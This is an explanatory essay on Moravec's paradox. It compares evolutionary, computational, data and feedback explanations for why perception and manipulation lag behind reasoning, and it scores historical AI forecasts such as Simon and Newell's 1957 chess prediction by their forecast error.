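# Moravec's paradox and the record of AI forecasts

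## What Moravec's paradox says, and how a forecast error is measured

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks that are hard for people are comparatively easy for machines, while perception and movement, which are easy for people, are hard for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who stated it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

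Moravec's remark was about how unevenly AI had progressed, not about forecasters. People now often use it to explain why AI forecasts go wrong too. In this account, machines mastered games and mathematics sooner than experts expected, and took longer than expected to see, handle objects and use language. This may be true, but checking it requires dated forecasts, a fixed way to measure how far each one missed, and care about what the paradox implies.

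### The remark and its variants

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, had noticed a similar pattern a few years before Moravec's book. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) pointed to the order in which programs had appeared. A 1956 program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon found proofs in mathematical logic. James Slagle's 1961 program solved calculus problems well enough to get an A on an MIT exam. Programs that could stack children's blocks and put them away in boxes, like Terry Winograd's, came only around 1970. Minsky called this "a somewhat unexpected paradox" and estimated that Slagle's program contained about a hundred facts, while Winograd's needed something like a thousand fragments of knowledge, of more varied kinds. He wrote that expert thinking is often simpler than children's play, and added in a footnote to "often", "but certainly not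 always".

Minsky returned to the point in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. One chapter, *Uncommon Sense*, repeats the sequence of logic, calculus and blocks. Another, *Easy Things Are Hard*, describes the experience behind it. In the late 1960s, Minsky and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that could play with blocks, using a mechanical hand and a television camera. They and their students had to write programs to find the edges of the blocks, recognize the hand, and check by touch that things were where they seemed to be. Even the rule that you don't take a block out of the tower you are building, which no adult needs to be told, turned out to be a problem. Minsky came to think that everyday tasks were much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard.

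In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) put his view more strongly than he had in 1988: "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He attributed the gap to evolution and to the large amount of computation that vision takes. His best illustration was chess, which requires reasoning to choose the moves, and perception and action to make them. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred players, as long as someone typed in the moves. The only machines that could find and move ordinary chess pieces were complicated and often failed.

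The best-known wording of the paradox comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, not Moravec. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Pinker wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

Pinker's slogan covers much more than Moravec's sentence, which compared particular tasks and said "comparatively". The slogan has no such limits, and taken literally it is false, since tic-tac-toe is easy for people and machines alike. Pinker also added language. His example is a four-year-old who can recognize a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room and answer a question, whereas Moravec's one-year-old can't answer questions. Pinker counted understanding a sentence among the "hard easy problems", and he suggested stumping a computer by asking it whether zebras wear underwear. Moravec had moved some way in this direction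 by 1991, when he listed common sense among the things computers were bad at, but his 1988 sentence mentions neither common sense nor language. So whether a forecast about language tests Moravec's paradox depends on whose version is meant.

Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, applied the remark to the researchers themselves. In his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, he wrote that early AI took intelligence to be "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, symbolic integration and proving theorems. Telling a coffee cup from a chair, or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room, didn't count because a child of four or five could do it. Newell had dismissed the general idea behind the paradox as a "myth" in 1983, but it was conventional wisdom by the time Brooks wrote.

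### Three claims that people run together

When someone cites Moravec's paradox, they may mean any of these:

- **Computation:** some tasks need more computation than others, and seeing a room needs more than playing chess.
- **Order:** machines achieve tasks in a certain sequence, with reasoning before perception and movement.
- **Forecast errors:** forecasters put reasoning milestones too far in the future, and perception and movement milestones too near.

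It is tempting to read these as one argument in which each step leads to the next, but neither step holds.

What machines achieve first depends on what people try first, and that depends partly on equipment. Chess would probably have had a head start over vision even if vision had required little computation. Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, describes how computer vision researchers in the early 1960s had to photograph a scene on film, make a print, fix it to a drum, and turn the drum in front of a single light sensor to get an array of numbers. By the late 1970s a camera could feed a computer directly, but this took twenty or thirty pounds of equipment that cost tens of thousands of dollars. A chess program needed a keyboard and a printer. Alan Turing had anticipated this in 1948, when he concluded that sensors and motors might not be good enough yet and that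 games and cryptography were better places to start.

The step from order to forecast errors fails for a simpler reason, because an error depends on what the forecaster believed. In an invented example, a machine first beats the world chess champion in 2000, and in 2015 a machine first names the objects in ordinary photographs as well as a person does. Three people made forecasts in 1990. Each error is the year the event happened minus the year the forecaster gave.

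| Forecaster | Chess forecast | Chess error | Vision forecast | Vision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who thinks seeing is the simple part | 2010 | −10 (early) | 2000 | +15 (late) |
| Carl, who knows the paradox | 2000 | 0 | 2015 | 0 |
| Nina, who knows the paradox and overdoes it | 1995 | +5 (late) | 2040 | −25 (early) |

In this world, vision takes more computation than chess and arrives fifteen years later, regardless of who is forecasting. Ruth makes exactly the errors that people blame on Moravec's paradox. Carl makes no errors because he has already allowed for the paradox, while Nina makes the opposite errors to Ruth's.

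Real forecasters differed in the same way. In 1978 Moravec was finishing a thesis at Stanford on a robot that could see, and arguing with John McCarthy, the founder of the AI laboratory there. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that McCarthy believed existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec disagreed because he had watched his computer take hours to match the views from two cameras. They worked in the same laboratory with much the same evidence, but a date from McCarthy would have had a very different error from one given by Moravec.

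Knowing the paradox doesn't guarantee accurate dates either. In 1991 Moravec expected a first generation of general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, and thought some of them would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. No such machine was on sale in 2010. As far as anyone could tell, he was right about the order in which machines would gain abilities, but his dates were too early.

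A chess or logic milestone can come early only if someone expected it to take longer. But Minsky recalled in 1982 that researchers could see from the start that programming a computer to do logic would not be hard, and that people who thought of the mind as mostly logical therefore expected quick progress on whatever people use logic for. Those people could easily have been too optimistic about perception, but it is harder to see how a theorem-prover could have surprised them. We would have to check the record of forecasts to learn whether other forecasters were more doubtful.

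The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, complains that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically, although people use it as a guide to which capabilities will come next. His proposed test would rate how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then plot one rating against the other. That would provide evidence about difficulty, and perhaps about the order in which capabilities arrive, but a test of forecast errors needs data on what people expected and when it happened.

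### Measuring the error

A *milestone* is a stated AI achievement definite enough that one can say whether and when a machine met it. "Computers will understand us" is not a milestone. "A program will beat the world chess champion in a match" is. The *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone an even chance, or, for a group, the date given by its middle member. Then

forecast error = year the milestone was met − year of the median forecast.

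The error is negative if the milestone came earlier than forecast and positive if it came later. If the median forecast was 2025 and a machine reached the milestone in 2016, the error is −9 years. "Early" and "late" always describe the milestone here. The sign is easy to get backwards because people who say a forecast was "too early" usually mean that the milestone came late.

A median forecast gives a milestone an even chance of arriving before the forecast date, so a single early arrival is very weak evidence of poor forecasting. A good forecaster should see about half of the milestones arrive early. Errors that differed consistently by type of task would be informative.

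For an *unmet milestone*, one that no machine has achieved yet, we can only put a lower bound on the error. Suppose a forecaster gave 2015 for a household robot that nobody has built by the end of 2026. The error is at least +11 years and growing. If the forecast was 2040, the error is at least −14 years, so it could still turn out to be negative or positive. Averaging only the errors for milestones that have been met leaves out the ones that are running late. If more of those involve robots than games, it also makes the robot forecasts look better than they were.

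The measured error depends on whose forecast you use, as Ruth, Carl and Nina show, and on when they made it. A forecast made in 1960 can miss by fifty years, while one made in 2015 of an event in 2016 can be too early by at most one year. Comparing a chess forecast from the 1950s with a robotics forecast from the 2010s therefore doesn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the date. The cleanest comparisons use forecasts on both subjects made by the same people at the same time.

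The definition of success can matter just as much. For Moravec's chess computers, typed moves are enough if the milestone is "play at grandmaster level", but if the machine must also pick up the pieces, nobody had met the milestone in 1991. Pinker describes an early round of the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that pass as human in conversation. Judges had to keep to one topic and avoid "trickery or guile", and they spent about seven minutes on each conversation. About half of them mistook the winning program for a person, but taken together they ranked every human as more humanlike than any of the programs. A forecast that a program would "fool people in conversation" by 2010 could therefore be nearly twenty years too cautious on a generous reading, while on a strict reading the milestone was still unmet in 1994.

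In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec explains that he extrapolated from the retina to the whole brain, and from the falling price of computing to a $10,000 computer as powerful as the brain by about 2020 or 2030. This is a forecast about hardware, but readers have disagreed about whether he was also giving a date for human-level AI. Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide that before calculating an error.

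### The account to be tested

In these terms, the common account is that milestones came early in *formal tasks*, which have explicit rules and checkable answers, such as board games, proofs and programs with tests. Milestones came late in *perception* (working out what is there from images, sound or touch), *manipulation* (handling physical objects with a robot's arms or hands) and language. Language is part of the account because of Pinker rather than Moravec.

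On the common account, forecast errors are negative for formal tasks, which arrived earlier than predicted, and positive for the rest. A weaker version of the claim is only that formal milestones did better against their forecasts than the others did. If chess had come twenty years late and vision fifty, the weaker version would hold but the common account would be wrong, because forecasters would have been too optimistic about both. Only the common account, if right, gives a reason to expect formal milestones sooner than forecasters say.

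Of the several kinds of evidence on this question, expert surveys come closest to what the definition needs, because the same people, in the same year, put a date on each of many different tasks. Individual researchers have made dated predictions since 1957, but they seldom attached probabilities, and people tend to remember the embarrassing predictions. Forecasts of which jobs machines would take first often give a ranking or a level of risk without a date, so they are better for checking the predicted order than for measuring error. Developers of self-driving cars and robots have announced many dates, but a company's launch target may not be anyone's honest median estimate. Entrants in forecasting contests give the probability of a result by a fixed day, which allows careful scoring, but the contests cover short periods and mostly recent tasks.

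## Why perception and movement might be harder to build than reasoning

Researchers have attributed the order in which machines gain abilities to evolution, computing power, the supply of training data, and how easily a machine can check whether it got something right. Forecasts depend on which explanation is correct. If seeing is hard because it takes a lot of computation, it should get easier as computers get cheaper, and a forecaster could use the trend in computer prices to estimate when machines will be able to do it. If handling objects is hard because there are few recordings of robots doing it, faster computers won't help much until someone makes more.

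### Evolution

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation in a passage of *Mind Children* that *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes. He argued that natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for something like a billion years, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". For this to imply anything about machines, abilities must also become better engineered the longer selection works on them, and well-engineered abilities must be harder for people to copy. AI should then manage chess and mathematics early, and vision, walking and handling objects late. It should also manage language fairly early, because language evolved recently too, but this conflicts with Pinker's version of the paradox.

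In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) also argued that arithmetic is a simple task that people find hard because it suits their brains badly. A clerk adding up figures uses faculties that evolved for recognizing berries and wielding hunting sticks, and has to ignore everything else they would normally notice. Arithmetic also requires more accuracy than gathering, since one missed digit can ruin a calculation but a dropped berry does no harm. The cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator had no irrelevant perceptions to suppress.

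Twelve years before *Mind Children*, Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, because evolution had produced it more than once. He described a film of an octopus working out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl with a lobster inside, although its ancestors had split from ours when both were something like a hydra. But the octopus also evolved its eyes independently, so by the same argument vision should be easy to build too.

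Narayanan objects to the step from "reasoning is new" to "reasoning is easy". A new ability may be a thin layer on top of older ones, in which case a machine without the older ones can't have it. Moravec partly conceded this when he wrote that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. He had in mind programs like STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs worked only in *closed domains*, where the rules and situations are fully specified. They broke down in *open domains*, which can present cases nobody listed, because reasoning there takes common sense, which believers in the paradox say is hard for machines.

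By 2000 Moravec would have agreed with much of this. He thought reasoning programs were superb at tasks people can consciously explain, but expected them to lack verbal common sense for decades. In his plan, robots would first acquire the abilities of lizards, then those of mammals and small primates, and only a later, humanlike generation would reason abstractly. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador expected a similar order in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He knew of no principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks, so he thought human intelligence might be a small step from mouse intelligence, once someone had built a machine with a mouse's intelligence. On this view, general reasoning comes after perception and movement, and only narrow, closed kinds of reasoning come before them, which is not the order people usually draw from the paradox.

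Language models have since learned to converse fluently and prove new theorems, while nobody has built a robot with a mouse's all-round competence. This is evidence against the strong form of the objection, that a machine can't reason without the sensorimotor foundation. It isn't conclusive, because the models learned from text by people who had that foundation, and they may have picked up some of it through the text.

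Another difficulty is how a billion years of experience could get into a brain. Zador calculated how much of it the genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store at most about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, since 2<sup>37</sup> is roughly the number of neurons. So a full wiring diagram would need

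10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits,

which is several hundred thousand times what the genome can store. (Zador puts it at six orders of magnitude or more.) The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a finished design.

Zador thinks that most animal behavior is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice dig burrows typical of their species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. A follow-up paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, treats the genome as a lossy compression of the brain's wiring. It proposes that compressing a circuit into such a small code selects simple wiring patterns that the brain can reuse.

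If evolution spent its time perfecting a short set of rules, engineers only have to find some rules that work, not reproduce a billion years of detail. Finding them could take a century or could happen next year. Zador's example is the convolutional network, which made modern image recognition possible. It applies the same small pattern of connections across the whole picture, an idea its designers took partly from the visual cortex. The evolutionary explanation gives a reason to expect perception to be hard, but it is little help in predicting when the problem will be solved, or how fast progress will be once somebody has a good idea.

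### Computation

A computational explanation should do better on dates. It says that a task is hard for a machine if it takes many operations, that seeing takes an enormous number of them without our noticing, and that deliberate reasoning takes few. Reasoning should come early, and perception should come once computers are fast enough and cheap enough. Moravec's 1976 essay put numbers on this:

1. The human optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated the eye as sending pictures of a million pixels.
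2. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges. He took this to mean a thousand operations per picture.
3. The eye handles ten pictures a second, which makes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.
4. A PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million. A million pixels would take 160 seconds.
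5. The human visual system was therefore 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times as fast.

Moravec then cut the gap tenfold, because a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s. His second method assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. It could then produce 40 trillion bits a second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum. The first method covers only vision and the second covers the whole nervous system, so the agreement between their results is partly luck.

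He estimated the date by extrapolating the cost of electronics, which had fallen tenfold every five years since the early 1950s. He expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, because microprocessors were about to reach a mass market, and then tenfold over the following five. In 1976, $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand such machines. By 1986, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million of them, closing the gap. Without the mass-market jump, the same fall in cost would have taken until 1991.

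In a short reply that May, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, John McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He already believed, as Moravec later recalled, that computers lacked only the right programs, though he was less sure of this for vision. He allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. But he rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

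He then used Moravec's figures against him. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, for one complete picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model, the same work would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. So anyone who knew a brute-force method for vision could already demonstrate it, slowly, on a single picture.

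This is a good reply, and it shows that speed wasn't all that was missing in 1976. Nobody had a program that would see if only you waited long enough. But slow computers also make it harder to find the program. Moravec's essay argued that with more power, researchers could try rival schemes and see which worked, and at two days a picture they could try very few. The problem is worse for programs that learn from examples. Zador mentions an image system that trained on more than 10 million of them. At 160,000 seconds each, one pass through that many examples would have kept a PDP-10 busy for about 50,000 years. (A modern network doesn't perform Moravec's thousand operations, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

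Moravec's date for the hardware was about 14 to 24 years too early, depending on which of his estimates is used. In 2000 he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion calculations a second, or about a million of that year's PCs. His 1976 figure, a million PDP-10s at about a million instructions a second each, comes to 1 trillion, a hundredth of the later estimate. If a PC cost about $1,000, then $1 million in 2000 bought roughly 100 billion calculations a second, which matched his reduced 1976 figure for vision. He also reported that PCs were doubling in power every year. At that rate, $1 million would have bought the full 1976 target by about 2003 and the 2000 target by about 2010.

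Working vision came soon after the hardware. Narayanan dates the breakthrough in object recognition to 2012 or 2013 and attributes it to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, on graphics processors. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, and he thinks vision had to wait for the processors. Zador also credits computing power, and adds that nobody could easily have collected the large sets of labeled images before the era of Google. So Moravec was broadly right about what vision needed, though McCarthy was right that the solution wasn't known in 1976.

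The computational explanation fits other evidence less well. Chess is the standard example of reasoning that takes little computation, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had to search an enormous number of positions to win. And if computation were the only obstacle, robots should have become good at handling objects soon after computers became good at recognizing them.

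### Optimization pressure, data and variation

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares the computation used by the brain and by AI systems. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that the brain's 100 trillion connections each fire between 1 and 100 times a second. That makes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, about the same as one H100, a processor that AI companies use in data centers. A person lives about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the brain has 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations to learn with in that time. Leading AI systems are already trained with more computation than this, and far more data. Erdil concludes that if people are still better at something, their brains must be using better algorithms for it.

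He agrees with Moravec that evolution found those algorithms, but thinks a skill's age alone doesn't explain why it is hard to build. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Selection must also have favored improvement, and communicating well helps an animal little if the rest of its species communicates badly. Perception and movement are old, and getting better at them always gave an animal an advantage. Reasoning is too recent for selection to have improved it much.

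Machines can partly make up for worse algorithms with more data. Erdil therefore expects machines to master a task early if natural selection has done little to optimize the brain for it and plenty of training data exists. Language meets both conditions, which he says is why fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. Like Zador, he accepts that the genome is too small to hold the brain's wiring, but he infers that the brain learns most of its skills during life. He thinks evolution optimized the brain's architecture and its way of learning.

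Erdil suggests that the paradox surprises us because we judge how hard a task is by how much better the best people are at it than everyone else. Natural selection tends to remove such differences from abilities that matter for survival. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. We call chess hard and walking easy because people vary much more at chess. Erdil concludes, as a rule of thumb, that the wider the gap between the median person and the best person with equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task.

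The rule has exceptions. People hardly vary at tic-tac-toe because the game has a low ceiling, not because of selection. Surgeons presumably differ a good deal in skill, yet Erdil expects surgery to be automated late because it takes dexterity. He presents variation as one signal among many and admits that it doesn't always work.

From these premises he predicted that machines would automate the following relatively early:

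- abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that takes no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he expected humans to keep the jobs themselves

He expected work that depends on perception and dexterity to come later, and gave car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons as examples. Not all in-person work belongs in this group, since teachers and pharmacists mostly work face to face but don't need unusual dexterity. He gave no dates and didn't rank the jobs within the first group, so we can't measure his forecast error and can only check whether the first group is getting ahead of the second.

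By late 2026, perception and movement were clearly harder to build than reasoning. In September, Steve Newman wrote in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that virtually all visible AI progress was in work that happens inside a computer, and that there was no robot equivalent of ChatGPT. In December, Mack DeGeurin reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026) that robots were at last learning to fold a single towel. Meanwhile, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

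AI research and software were further along than plumbing, but the results were uneven. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Efosa Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's David Owen (2026) gave an early answer of no. Art and management are harder to judge because Erdil named no test for either.

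In December 2024 chatbots were already fluent and no general-purpose household robot existed, so anyone who expected more of the same would have written a list similar to Erdil's. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, made a bolder claim about science. He disagreed with a well-known estimate that had treated a need for scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models. He thought such jobs were exposed to automation, because evolution never gave people efficient algorithms for science. Progress in mathematics has so far supported his view, but the evidence from the rest of science is less clear.

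### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, explains the difficulty of robot manipulation by a shortage of training data, without appealing to evolutionary history. Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He accepts that general-purpose models need very large amounts of varied data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video together with the motor commands that produced the movement, and the largest dataset of this kind that he knew of held about one year's worth.

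Companies mostly collect such data by having people operate robots remotely, one towel at a time. Goldberg considers two shortcuts and thinks that neither will work soon:

- **Simulation.** A simulator can generate unlimited practice, and this works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for manipulation, which depends on friction, on slight bending, and on exactly where the surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
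- **Video.** YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people using their hands. But nobody can yet recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from ordinary video.

The evolutionary explanation wrongly predicts that walking should be harder to copy than manipulation, because animals moved around long before any of them had dexterous hands. Robots could do backflips while they still struggled to handle a towel. The availability of training data explains this better than evolutionary age does, since walking is easier to simulate than manipulation.

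Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years overstates the problem because it assumes that people will keep collecting about a year of data per year, which he doesn't expect. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. He proposes using conventional engineering to build robots for narrow jobs, putting them to work, and training better robots on the data they record. Ambi's robots gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages.

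Others think collecting data is already getting much cheaper. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favor planning methods credits two designs. ALOHA is a low-cost set of arms that a person can teach by operating them, and a complete mobile kit with four arms costs about what one research arm used to. UMI lets people record demonstrations without a robot. The roboticist concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually", and that getting good data will still take people a lot of tedious work.

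Not everyone accepts that data is the main obstacle. Goldberg moderated a debate on the question at a robotics conference in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) wrote it up in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. With more training data, it began recovering from mistakes in ways that programmers once had to code by hand. Aude Billard replied that robotics differs from vision and language because real-world data is scarce and the tasks vary without limit. Leslie Kaelbling warned that systems without physical models may work "until they suddenly don't".

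Some of the obstacles are mechanical, and more data can't fix them. Newman notes that a human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it in some respects, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and robots' tiny touch sensors wear out under heavy use.

Children learn to handle objects without 100,000 years of practice. Zador calculates that a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get as many labeled examples as one image system used. A shortage of data is a problem only for a learner that needs a lot of it, and evolution may be why children don't. If so, the two explanations are compatible, and the lack of recordings explains why machines can't yet learn to handle objects by training on far more data than children need.

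### Feedback in closed and open domains

Mathematics and AI research are in the same item on Erdil's list. Both are recent skills that natural selection has hardly shaped, yet machines are doing much better at mathematics than at AI research. A likely reason is that checking a proof takes far fewer resources than finding out whether a research idea was any good.

Narayanan suggests an alternative to the evolutionary explanation, based on how easily machines can get feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn each result immediately, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get an instant, accurate verdict on each. If machines improve mainly through huge numbers of trials with reliable feedback, they should do well earlier in closed domains, where the rules determine who won, than in open ones, where judging a result takes an expert's time or years of waiting.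 Narayanan adds that gaps in human knowledge also limit machines, since an AI doctor can't use reasoning alone to make up for what medicine hasn't yet discovered.

Jay Kruer's blog post *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026) describes pure mathematics as the best case for LLMs. A theorem's statement is already an exact specification, which mathematicians may have examined for decades, and the proof checker Lean can verify the proof. In most fields, somebody would first have to write down exactly what counts as success, and Kruer argues that this can take more effort than doing the work. His example is processor design, where by his anecdotal count about three engineers work on specification and validation for every one who works on design.

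In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. They had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This fits the feedback explanation, although Kapoor and his colleagues call it a first result and plan to repeat the test with better models.

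Language fits this explanation, even though nobody can specify what makes a paragraph good. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word, and the text supplies the right answer every time. That gives the model billions of easy checks on whether it sounds like a person, but none on whether what it writes is true or wise. The explanation therefore predicts that models will write fluently well before they can argue reliably.

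OpenAI's figures are harder to explain. People can usually test the speed and correctness of code that runs models, yet OpenAI's agents did so badly on this work. Either those tests miss a lot of what matters, or easy checking isn't enough when a task is complicated.

Manipulation has the reverse problem. Anyone can see whether a towel is folded, but every attempt takes real time and can break something, and simulators can't reliably replace real attempts. Recognizing objects is perception, but once people have labeled a large set of pictures, a computer can instantly check a program's answers against the labels. The feedback explanation therefore predicts that AI will master closed parts of perception early and open parts of reasoning late, so it doesn't divide tasks into perception and reasoning. It also doesn't depend on how old a skill is.

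### Where the predictions differ

Every explanation predicts that games come early and manipulation late, so those two tasks can't show which explanation is right. Vision and language are more useful. In the table, "early" and "late" are relative to the other tasks, not to anyone's forecast.

| Explanation | Games | Mathematics | Language | Vision | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, by age of skill | Early | Early | Fairly early | Late | Late |
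| Computation | Early, unless the search is huge | Early | Unclear: text is compact, but understanding it may not be | Late, until hardware is cheap | Late, then soon after vision |
| Erdil: selection pressure and data | Early | Early, once there is enough data | Early | Late, but sooner where images are plentiful | Late |
| Data alone | Early, because programs can generate games | Middling: few expert examples, though machines can make more | Early | Middling, once the web supplied images | Late |
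| Feedback | Early | Early where a computer can check the proof | Fluency early, sound argument late | Early for labeled pictures, late for unfamiliar scenes | Late, because real trials are slow |

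## Predictions by individual researchers, 1957 to 2014

Every explanation of Moravec's paradox implies that games should be among the first things machines master. Yet the most famous early forecast about a game, that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, came true thirty years late. The forecasts that proved too pessimistic came mostly from sceptics and from people writing much later.

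Most of these forecasters gave a deadline, such as "within ten years", and few gave odds. Someone confident that a milestone will arrive by a deadline presumably has a somewhat earlier median estimate, meaning the date by which they give it an even chance. Measuring the error from the deadline therefore understates how late the milestone was. Similarly, someone who says "not before 2000" probably has a median later than 2000, so measuring from 2000 understates how early the milestone came.

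### Ten years for chess and a theorem

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his partner on the 1956 logic program. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years, which the blog Conversable Economist reproduces:

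- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Only the chess and theorem predictions are definite enough to date.

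Simon and Newell based their predictions on heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down a search, as well as on faster computers. They distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from the ill-structured problems that executives mostly face. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find the right words, and there is no formula for that. They thought heuristics would let computers solve ill-structured problems too.

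Their evidence came mostly from closed domains. Their own program found proofs in logic, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. They also mentioned a program that could tell a letter A from a letter O. Because nobody had an efficient method for finding proofs, they put proof-finding in the same class as drafting a sick-leave policy, so success at finding proofs looked like evidence about drafting policies.

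Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the forecast error for chess is 1997 − 1967 = +30 years.

The theorem is harder to score. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 mailing-list post, suggests a 1996 result as the closest match, 29 years later than predicted. A program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that Robbins algebras are Boolean, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for more than 60 years. But the post notes that the program didn't discover the theorem, since Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s, so on a strict reading the milestone took even longer.

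In a 1994 interview, Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. That factor was about right, since chess took 40 years instead of 10. He had also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem, and he must have had some earlier theorem in mind, because the Robbins conjecture was not proved until 1996.

The mathematician Richard Bellman responded to Simon and Newell's predictions with a sarcastic letter, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which advised forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell wrote in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) that Bellman thought their forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The forecasts did prove incorrect, at least about the dates.

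Herbert Gelernter, who built a program that proved geometry theorems, made an even shorter forecast. He wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found no sign of this two years after the deadline. But Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Gelernter as recalling that the dominant opinion in 1957 was that no geometry machine would exist by 1960. If Gelernter remembered correctly, at least one formal milestone came earlier than most experts expected, which supports the common account. However, he built the machine himself, and people who succeed at something often remember more doubters than there were.

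### Simon's 1960 essay

In 1960 Simon wrote an essay looking ahead to 1985, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* The economist Richard Langlois, who thinks the essay deserves more attention than Simon's famous predictions, quotes the relevant passages in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002).

Simon gave the same order of difficulty that Moravec would describe 28 years later. "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", he wrote, than from replacing the brain. Machines had already taken over many simple, repetitive tasks that need an eye, a brain and a hand. People still had an advantage in using their senses and hands flexibly, and in walking over rough ground to wherever they were needed.

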